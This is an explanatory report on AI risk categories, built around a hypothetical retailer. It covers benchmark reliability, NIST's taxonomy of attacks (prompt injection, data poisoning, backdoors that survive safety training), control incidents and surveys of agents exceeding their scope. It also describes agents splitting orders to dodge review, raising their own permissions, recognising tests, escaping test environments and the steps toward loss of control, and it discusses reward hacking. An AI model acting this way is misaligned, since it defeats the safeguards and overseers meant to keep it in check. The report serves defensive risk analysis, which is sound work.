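*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, measures how consistently current models answer questions. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single attempt, and the chance that it answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

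The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%.

| Model | One try | Same question, four times | All four questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

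In these results, pⁿ is more accurate for groups of different questions than for repeated tries at the same question. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the single-try rate to the 16th power predicts about 49%, far below the actual 80.5%. A model that fails a question once often fails it every time, so repeated tries are not independent. Different questions in a group are much closer to independent, and raising 93.8% to the fourth power gives 77.4%, only about three points too low.

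On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking the chatbot the same question several times and comparing the answers will therefore catch only the errors it makes inconsistently.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The retailer should therefore be more careful about letting its chatbot judge photographs of damaged goods than about letting it read order dates. In 42 cases, mostly from small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. This adds to the problem of opacity, because a sound explanation doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

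These figures are not error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which makes the exam harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. Individual human testers made mistakes too, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. Still, the gap between success on one try and consistent success remains, though newer models are narrowing it. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the strict measure, nine points below GPT-6.2 Astra. This trend is more encouraging than the one Rabanser and colleagues found, although their tests involved agents using tools and these did not.

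### Errors that no performance measure can find

Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and value alignment from their definition of reliability, and the same exclusions apply to the business category. An error rate for ordinary customers doesn't predict what happens when an attacker searches for a request that fails. Each measure also compares outputs with a target that somebody has already set, so if the retailer's returns policy is unfair, a chatbot that applies it perfectly still has an error rate of zero. SR 26-2 notes that an accurate model can be high-risk when people misuse it, but a badly chosen target can do harm even when everyone uses the model as intended.

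Performance measures are also reliable only if a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The international report found that models now recognise tests more often, which makes this less safe to assume. If the retailer's test requests all have order numbers beginning with "TEST", a system could follow the policy only on those requests and still score 100%.

The retailer can make this harder by checking a random sample of real decisions, chosen after the chatbot has made them, so that the chatbot has no sign of which ones staff will examine. But random checks often miss rare misbehaviour. If the chatbot breaks the rules in one decision out of 10,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

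## Security risks: attacks on and through AI systems

Security risk is the risk that someone attacks an AI system or uses it to attack something else. Business and research lists match more closely here than in any other category because both start from an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Businesses and researchers also contribute to some of the same work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, and its authors include people from Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists PwC, Boston Consulting Group and Princeton researchers among those who answered NIST's request for advice on securing agents.

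### How NIST sorts attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack in five ways:

| Dimension | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive (such as a credit score) or generative (such as a chatbot) |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability: stop others using the system. Integrity: make it produce what the attacker wants. Privacy: extract restricted information. Misuse (generative systems only): get round the owner's restrictions |
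| Attacker's capabilities | Control over training data, the model, its source code, its inputs or the documents it reads; or only the ability to send it questions |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full ("white-box"), partial ("grey-box"), or little or none ("black-box") |

Availability and integrity are standard goals in computer security, and "privacy" here includes what security departments usually call confidentiality. A company's security staff can therefore use most of this scheme without learning new concepts.

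A fraudster might attach a document to a refund request, with hidden instructions for the retailer's chatbot to approve the payment. This is an attack on a generative system at deployment. The goal is to compromise the system's integrity, the capability is control over a document the system reads, and the fraudster needs almost no knowledge of the model. A dishonest contractor who alters the past refund decisions used to train the chatbot has the same goal, but acts during training and needs control over the training data, so screening attachments would not stop the attack.

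White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and researchers study them mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical, since the attacker needs only the access an ordinary customer has.

The 2025 taxonomy has less than a page on agent security. NIST's draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December, adds a separate index of attacks on agents and keeps the hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. Agents deserve the extra attention because they feed the results of each action back into the model as new input. Every web page or message an agent reads gives an attacker another opening, and a successful attack can result in a payment rather than just a bad answer.

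### What happens in each attack

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. The attacker may want to make the model's results worse in general or to change its answers in a few chosen cases. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or pattern. Developers of large models are easy targets because they collect text from all over the web. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content of its pages.

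A supplier can also tamper with the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both a customer's further training and additional safety training. The retailer therefore can't count on training with its own refund records to remove a backdoor, and its tests would probably miss one unless they happened to include the trigger.

An evasion attack alters the model's input, not the model itself, often in ways that people don't notice. Researchers have altered images to make a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A customer of the retailer might alter a photograph so that the system reports damage where an employee would see none.

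Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or other data the system can read. An attacker might work out whether a person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, this could reveal that the person was a patient there. Generative models can make privacy attacks easier because they sometimes repeat private text when a user simply asks for it. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached it to the wrong person.

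One defence, differential privacy, limits how much any single record can affect what comes out. In its simplest form, the rule is:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

The same bound must hold with the two sides swapped. A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. But strong protection makes a model less accurate, so organisations often choose much larger values. Vassilev and colleagues give 19.61 for the 2020 US census, which puts the factor above 300 million. The real protection may be far better than this worst case, but the formula alone no longer shows it, so they also recommend testing the protection with simulated attacks.

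In model theft, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy, which usually performs similarly but is not identical. Differential privacy does not prevent this. Theft costs the developer money, and it also helps with other attacks, because the thief can practise on the copy unobserved and learn much more about the real system before attacking it.

Prompt injection, the attack in the fraudster's document, works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Programmers learned to fix a similar flaw in older database software by keeping commands separate from data, but language models have no equally reliable separation. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in something the system will read later, so the victim may be an honest employee who asked for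 a summary of an email. A related attack, the jailbreak, is a request designed to get round a model's restrictions on harmful output.

### Why defences have to sit outside the model

Some encryption methods are mathematically proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning methods have no such proof, and that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work. A proof announced by NIST (2026), which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

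An attacker can also try again. If a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. Two organisations that replied to NIST cited attacks that adapt to the defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. Wallsten and Lam find that respondents broadly agree that indirect prompt injection is the top threat to agents and that defences inside the model are inadequate. Several respondents ask for at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. At the retailer, the payment software could refuse to send a refund anywhere except to the card that paid for the order. Hidden text couldn't change this rule, because the payment software doesn't read the text.

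### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and PwC's four items

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of ten risks for developers and security teams. Its August 2026 list for language models starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Excessive agency means a system has more access or freedom than its job requires. It was sixth on the previous list (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

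OWASP (2026) bases the guide partly on thousands of real incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few of the recorded incidents involve prompt injection, the top entry. Such attacks may be rare so far, or victims may see an agent do something odd and never find the text that caused it. Either way, a company that estimates likelihood only from past incidents would give prompt injection a low score, even though practitioners have ranked it first three times in a row.

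OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents, with input from more than 100 experts. This list focuses more on what happens around the model, such as an agent's memory, its messages to other agents and the trust people place in it. The table compares PwC's four security items with NIST's taxonomy, all ten of OWASP's entries for language models, and some of its entries for agents. The names of the agent entries come from FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

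| PwC | NIST taxonomy | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Evasion; poisoning; prompt injection | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning |
| Privacy | Privacy attacks; model theft | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | No separate entry |
| Open-source software | Supply chain attacks | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
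| Cyber intrusion | Left to ordinary cybersecurity | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution; insecure inter-agent communication |
| No matching item | Attacks on availability; misuse | Excessive agency; unbounded consumption; misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation |

PwC's short list holds up fairly well because it covers most of the technical entries. "Open-source software" is too narrow, though, because a poisoned model can also come from a commercial supplier. PwC's "cyber intrusion" includes attacks that NIST's taxonomy leaves out, such as logging in to the chatbot's server with a stolen password. The bottom row matters most for the retailer, but none of PwC's four items would prompt anyone to ask whether the chatbot needs permission to change bank details.

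MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by stage of attack. The stages, called tactics, include reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting data out). In an attack on the retailer, the techniques might include finding out which model the chatbot uses, then planting an instruction in a document, and finally sending customers' addresses to an outside server. Because it follows an attack through its stages, ATLAS is the closest of these schemes to a complete threat model.

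OWASP maps its 2026 list to NIST and ATLAS, so a company can start with one and look up the others, though it may still need more than one. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover "only slices" of the threats. Cisco had an interest in making this argument because it was presenting its own framework, but the table supports it.

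### Attacks on the company, attacks with AI, and mass harm

The attacks described so far target AI systems, but criminals also use AI to attack companies, including those that have no AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes two cases. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly used stolen login details to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory where AI agents tested malicious code against different security products.

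A deployer's AI risk list normally covers attacks on its own systems. Criminals' use of AI more often goes in the general cybersecurity or fraud register, which is reasonable because the safeguards are mostly familiar. Multi-factor authentication would have made the February attack much harder, whether or not the attacker had AI. But when the risks are listed separately, each department may assume the other is responsible. NIST's generative AI profile puts both easier hacking and new ways to attack models under "information security", so a company that uses the profile should probably split that heading into two register entries with separate owners.

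No single company can see how common AI-assisted attacks are. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the US government's AI task force has discussed having critical sectors report these attacks. But the law that supports sharing such information was due to expire in December 2026.

Misuse that causes mass harm is a different problem. If someone used a company's AI service to help make a biological weapon, the victims would have no connection to that company. The retailer can do very little to prevent this. It can limit its chatbot to questions about orders and report suspicious use to the supplier, but anyone it turns away can go to another service built on the same model.

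Developers can do more, because a restriction in the model applies to every product built on it. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test whether it would help an attacker, and watch for suspicious patterns across many users. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat managing harmful uses as a challenge for model developers. Their taxonomy covers attempts to break a developer's restrictions but deliberately doesn't specify what the attacker wants to do afterwards, so a developer needs a separate threat model for weapons.

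When a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, anyone with the skill can remove the developer's restrictions by retraining the model to stop refusing. Safeguards then have to come from outside the AI industry. Most of these, such as controls on dangerous materials, policing and preparation for epidemics, need a government.

### Harm without an attacker

NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. That boundary is sensible for a study of attacks, but an agent that nobody has attacked may still do something harmful that looks exactly like the result of an attack. NIST's request for advice on agents did cover uncompromised models that still cause harm, for example because they pursue misaligned objectives. Anthropic and Microsoft replied that existing US definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes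 harm while using authorised access.

Some security lists already cover more than attacks. They include misinformation, which needs no attacker, and OWASP's agent list has an entry for "rogue agents". Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage whatever the cause. Investigation is harder to adapt to incidents without an attacker, because security staff look for an intruder, a stolen password or a planted instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Without such a category, the retailer's staff could search for an attacker, find none and close the case, leaving the agent running with the same permissions.

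## Control risks: from failed safeguards to loss of control

"Control risk" has three common meanings, which business risk lists do not distinguish. For auditors, it is the chance that a company's own checks miss an error. In corporate governance, it usually means that people oversee a system too weakly. For AI researchers, it is the risk that a system acts outside human direction. A company whose checks are excellent at catching errors can still have an AI agent that nobody can stop.

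### What auditors mean

Auditors want to avoid approving accounts that contain a serious error. They call the chance of doing so audit risk, and their standard model treats it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises if the company has no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail to prevent the error, or to find and correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors' own tests miss it as well.

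Suppose the retailer uses an AI system to enter suppliers' invoices in its accounts. With invented figures, there is a 50% chance of a serious error, a 20% chance that the retailer's monthly comparison of invoices with deliveries misses it, and a 30% chance that the auditors miss it too. Audit risk is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3%. If busy staff start skipping parts of the comparison and control risk rises to 60%, audit risk triples to 9%. The auditors can't do the retailer's checks for it, but they can test more invoices. To get back to 3%, they need a detection risk of 10%:

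detection risk = 0.03 ÷ (0.50 × 0.60) = 0.10

Many auditors rate the parts as "high" or "low" instead of choosing percentages, but the reasoning is the same. It doesn't depend on AI, since a clerk who types in invoices could produce the same figures. High control risk also doesn't mean that the invoice system is out of control, since the system may work exactly as it should while nobody checks the results.

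The model is harder to apply to an agent that can get around a check. Suppose staff review every purchase above $1,000 and catch 80% of mistaken orders. A purchasing agent whose large order is rejected might split it into several orders of $900. For those orders the control risk is 100%, although the safeguard works as designed. Auditors know this problem from human fraud. In their October 2026 guidance on AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A failure rate based on honest mistakes will therefore often be too low.

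### Weak oversight

Governance depends on whether somebody knows what a system is doing, has the authority to stop it and has time to look. The consultancy Gartner sorts agents by how much they may do alone. According to TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back*, an agent at the third level can write data and send messages, but only after a person approves each action. At the fourth level it acts by itself, and people review only exceptions, logs and overall results. Gartner recommends that companies add continuous monitoring at this level, quick ways to undo actions, and "circuit breakers" that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

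A company can weaken its oversight by deliberate choice as well as by neglect. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organisations had mature governance of AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that in several cases, repairing governance gaps after launch cost tens of millions. It calls these cases "operational failures" rather than "runaway intelligence".

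| Meaning | What goes wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | A safeguard misses an error | The monthly comparison overlooks an invoice that the system entered twice |
| Governance | People cannot oversee the system properly | Nobody knows which agents can place orders, or who may switch them off |
| Research | The system acts outside human direction | A purchasing agent opens a supplier account without permission and goes on ordering after staff revoke its access |

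PwC's undated list mixes the first and third meanings of "control" when it recommends "controls", meaning safeguards, against "rogue" and malevolent AI. The 2021 revision also added the governance meaning. A manager who follows the list's recommendation could document every safeguard, satisfy an auditor and mark "rogue AI" as dealt with, even if nobody has tested whether staff can stop the system.

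### Control incidents and near-misses

The October guidance gives companies a more exact term for the third meaning. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the developers' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

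NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident (in full, an "SI control incident", after the US government's new name for AI) as an occurrence with all of these features:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
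- The operator imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an occurrence that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies include near-misses because these events may reveal gaps in a company's safeguards before the gaps cause damage.

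The second condition does most of the work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that resolves IT tickets and also has access to the company's cloud console. While trying to fix a problem, it raises its own permissions without authorisation. How a company should classify this depends on why it happened:

| What happened | Did someone direct the action? | Likely classification |
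|---|---|---|
| The agent raised its permissions because that was a quick way to close the ticket | No | Control incident, if significant |
| The agent was about to do so when an alert led staff to stop it | No | Control near-miss |
| An attacker planted text in the ticket telling the agent to do it | Yes, an adversary | Cybersecurity incident |
| An authorised administrator told the agent to do it | Yes, the operator | Neither |

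The agencies say that prompt injection and deliberate backdoors count as instructions, but they don't settle every case. In the first row, the operator told the agent to close tickets, though not in this way. The test concerns the action, so setting a goal presumably doesn't count as instructing every step towards it. Still, people could reasonably disagree if the administrator had written "do whatever it takes to restore service". The agencies recommend that operators clearly state each task's scope and restrictions, which would also make incidents easier to classify.

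US law and NIST's existing guidelines define a cybersecurity incident differently, as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies. Such an incident targets information or a system, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

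This change is recent. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, gives a working definition that covers AI systems as victims or targets. NIST now lists an update to its general incident guidelines as future work.

### Who the guidance is for

The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Some of the practices may also apply to deployers, such as the retailer.

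In its press release, the NSA (2026) goes further than the guidance and encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. It also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that fall outside the user's intent. Under that wording, the planted text in the ticket would cause a control incident, because the user didn't intend the result. A breach that stayed inside a test environment might not count, because it had no real-world impact. Under the guidance, the breach would be a control incident and the planted text would not cause one, so a company that copies the press release into its procedures will classify incidents differently from one that copies the guidance.

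The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the technical advice is ordinary security work that would suit an AI purchasing agent as well as an unreleased model, such as giving the agent only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, running drills, and building a quick way to shut it down. Other advice is meant for more capable agents. For example, developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination, and look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

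Developers also need to check their monitoring. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. According to Johnson, Painter gave the volume of data as the reason. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. Two monitors that each miss 10% of breaches would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but could miss nearly 10% if they tended to miss the same breaches.

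### What companies report about their agents

Several surveys in 2026 asked companies how well they control their AI. The most relevant is by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm. According to TechInformed, 65% of respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. This includes 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss, caught before it had a material effect. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

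EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, sponsored the research. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

The survey's 65% figure doesn't separate agents that attackers had tricked from agents that acted without instruction, so it is not the share of companies that have had a control incident. "Near miss" also has a different meaning in EMA's results, where it describes an agent that had already gone out of scope but had done no material harm. The federal definition could count that as a full incident.

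The figure also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because even a tiny chance of a breach per action adds up over many actions. If about one action in 95,000 caused a breach, a company whose agents took 100,000 independent actions would have a 65% chance of at least one breach, and a company with ten times as many actions would almost certainly have one. Companies that use agents heavily will therefore report more breaches even if their agents are no worse.

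EMA's figures on safeguards are probably more reliable, because a security manager is likely to know whether a safeguard exists. In the same sample, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents and 46% could not easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. Without such a record, it would be hard to tell whether an action was uninstructed. These gaps also mean some breaches must go unnoticed. Seven organisations said they usually learned of such behaviour first from a customer or partner.

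EY (2026) announced its own survey in September, saying that companies' controls are not keeping pace with autonomous systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Nearly all (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among companies piloting or deploying agents, 47% admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deadline, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. That last figure covers AI incidents in general, so it could include a chatbot's wrong answers.

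The largest survey, in which the research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, asked more about oversight than about incidents. For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, points out that these are managers' beliefs about what their teams are running. Pogorelec names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. Of the companies that had introduced AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions", a single answer that covers both missing logs and agents that nobody could stop.

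Small changes in a question can produce very different results:

| Survey | Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence Security | An agent acted outside its scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Zenity | Agents exceed their permissions "occasionally" or "sometimes" | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Zenity | Agents never exceed their permissions | 8% |
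| EY and Oxford Economics, December | EY | At least one agent problem or near miss in the past year needed intervention or repair | 99% |

The second and third rows come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). For the last row, EY counted any problem that someone had to step in and fix, which would include an agent that got stuck. All three sponsors sell products or services that address the problem, so they had some reason to prefer a broad question. The surveys are decent evidence that agents often go beyond what companies intended and that many companies lack basic safeguards, but they provide little evidence about why the agents did this or how serious it was.

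### From a breach of scope to loss of control

Researchers use "loss of control" for something much worse than most of these breaches. If the IT agent raises its own permissions, staff can normally lower them and undo its changes. In a severe loss of control, people cannot readily stop the system or reverse its actions, and the effects may last and reach well beyond one company.

For the IT agent's breach to become that serious, it would have to go unnoticed until it was too late. The agent would also have to get a copy of its model running somewhere the company could not reach, and obtain the computing power or money to keep it running. It would then have to survive attempts to shut it down, or become so embedded in important services that shutting it down would do unacceptable damage. Each step requires further capabilities, further failures of safeguards, or both. No survey measures the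 chances of these later steps, so the 65% can't be turned into a probability of losing control.

The early steps still deserve attention because some safeguards against an ordinary breach also protect against a severe one, and many companies are slow to contain breaches. In EMA's survey, only 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% could detect one within hours but had to contain it by hand. In four hours, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 1,440 actions. Last summer's escapes went further than most companies' breaches because the models got out of the environments meant to hold them and affected outsiders. But an escape is not a lasting loss of control if it ends when the developer switches the model off.

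The cause of a breach also affects how well safeguards work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Calvin Newport, who thinks agents built on language models are a bad idea because their output is unpredictable, not because they have agendas of their own. If Newport is right, breaches should be scattered and fairly easy to spot. An agent that pursued an unwanted aim could make the same kind of breach repeatedly and might also conceal it. Limits on access help in both cases, but spot checks would work much better in the first.

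### Is ordinary oversight enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case that it is, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The fear, as they describe it, is that greater capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

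They prefer methods that companies already know from security and safety engineering to having a person approve every action. These methods include audits, monitoring, minimal access, circuit breakers and reversible actions. They argue that when a person must approve everything, the approver tends to stop checking carefully, or a less careful competitor wins the business. AI systems can help by judging proposed actions or passing uncertain cases to staff.

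Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that companies have good reasons to keep AI under control. Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and regulation can help where the profit motive is too weak. Companies also try new systems on less important work first. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything critical. A deceptive system might pass such trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

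Some companies do behave this way. In an Infosys and HfS Research report on 500 enterprises, cited by Business Standard, almost 60% said their most advanced agents did only simple, rule-based tasks, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. But other companies are moving faster than their safeguards. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, while 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Together with the 47% in EY's earlier survey who had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, this is fairly strong evidence that competition can push companies away from good oversight as well as towards it.

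The summer's escapes are a harder problem for the argument. Trying a system on unimportant work protects people only if the trial itself is safe, and these models harmed outside organisations while developers were testing them. Still, the escapes don't prove that ordinary methods fail. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the test environments lacked both proper technical controls and outside monitoring, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody had properly tried ordinary safeguards.

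Deception is probably the larger weakness. If a misaligned system behaves well only while it is being tested, a good record on minor tasks is poor evidence of how it will behave on major ones. Detection would have to improve at least as fast as the models' ability to deceive, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to hope for this but no proof. They also assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who work with AI. If Painter's testimony is accurate, AI already does most of the monitoring at the leading developers, so the people in charge depend heavily on systems they can't fully check.

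Narayanan and Kapoor name three exceptions to their optimism about accidents. Competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety despite the usual incentives. One company's agent might control so many devices that a single failure causes a catastrophe. An agent at an obscure company might also escape and copy itself. They treat this last case as misalignment and call the catastrophic version "speculative". Their main defences against it lie outside the AI system, such as stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure.

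The disagreement changes little for the retailer, because giving agents minimal access and having a tested way to switch them off are sensible on either view. It matters much more to developers and governments. The retailer can limit its own purchasing agent, but it cannot control an agent that escapes from another company.

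## Ethical risks and misspecified values

An AI agent can stay within all its access limits and still do harm if it pursues the wrong objective. Business taxonomies usually class this as ethical risk, which PwC describes as a conflict between a system's objective and the values of the organisation or society around it. The conflict can arise in at least three ways, some much easier for a deployer to detect than others.

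### Wrong objective, wrong measure, wrong learned aim

A company may choose an objective it should not have. For example, a retailer might tell its chatbot to pay out as little as possible, even to customers who are owed refunds. The chatbot does what the company asked, so the fault lies in the request. Researchers call this value misspecification, a term that also covers a badly chosen measure.

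A company can choose a good objective but measure it badly. For example, a retailer may want its chatbot to settle complaints fairly but score it by how few customers write back. A measure that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy, so this mismatch is a proxy failure. When a system exploits the gap between proxy and goal, as a fraud detector does when it flags every transaction, researchers call the behavior reward hacking or specification gaming.

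Even when the objective and the measure are right, training can produce a system that pursues a different goal. For example, a vendor might train a purchasing agent for a retailer and correctly score it on price, quality and delivery together. If the cheapest offer was also the best one in every training case, an agent that looks for the cheapest offer would score the same as one that looks for the best. The difference would appear only when the retailer's agent encountered a supplier selling broken goods cheaply and negotiated skilfully to buy them. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from an ordinary error because the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

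| Failure | Research name | Can the retailer detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Value misspecification | Usually, by reading the objective and asking the people it affects |
| Wrong measure | Proxy failure; reward hacking if the system exploits it | Often, by measuring the real goal separately |
| Wrong learned aim | Goal misgeneralisation | Rarely in normal use; it takes unusual test cases, and the developer is better placed to run them |

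Business and research lists categorise these failures differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public page for the AI Risk Repository, names reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as sources of "AI pursuing its own goals". A company that matches PwC's list to the repository by heading would probably look for them under discrimination instead.

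*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained on exploitable scores later became more likely to sabotage code and deceive people. In those cases, training on a wrong measure seems to have taught the models a wrong aim.

### How a good measure goes bad

Suppose the retailer counts a complaint as closed if the customer doesn't write back within a week. Assume that customers whose complaints the chatbot settles correctly never write back. Then:

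closed complaints = correctly settled complaints + complaints that customers gave up on

The chatbot can raise this number by solving problems or by wearing people out. With invented figures for every 100 complaints, three ways of answering might compare like this:

| Way of answering | Correctly settled (true goal) | Customer gave up | Closed (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the returns policy | 70 | 5 | 75 |
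| Check the order, then answer | 85 | 3 | 88 |
| Keep asking for the same documents | 40 | 56 | 96 |

If the chatbot only quotes the policy or checks the order, the closure rate is a good measure, because the method with more closures also settles more complaints. But repeatedly asking for documents has the highest closure rate and settles the fewest complaints. A manager who looked only at closures would see an improvement from 88 to 96.

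The trouble tends to start when there is pressure for a higher score. The last 15 complaints may be hard to settle because somebody has to inspect the goods. Once the chatbot has dealt with the easy cases, the simplest way left to raise its score may be to make customers give up. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

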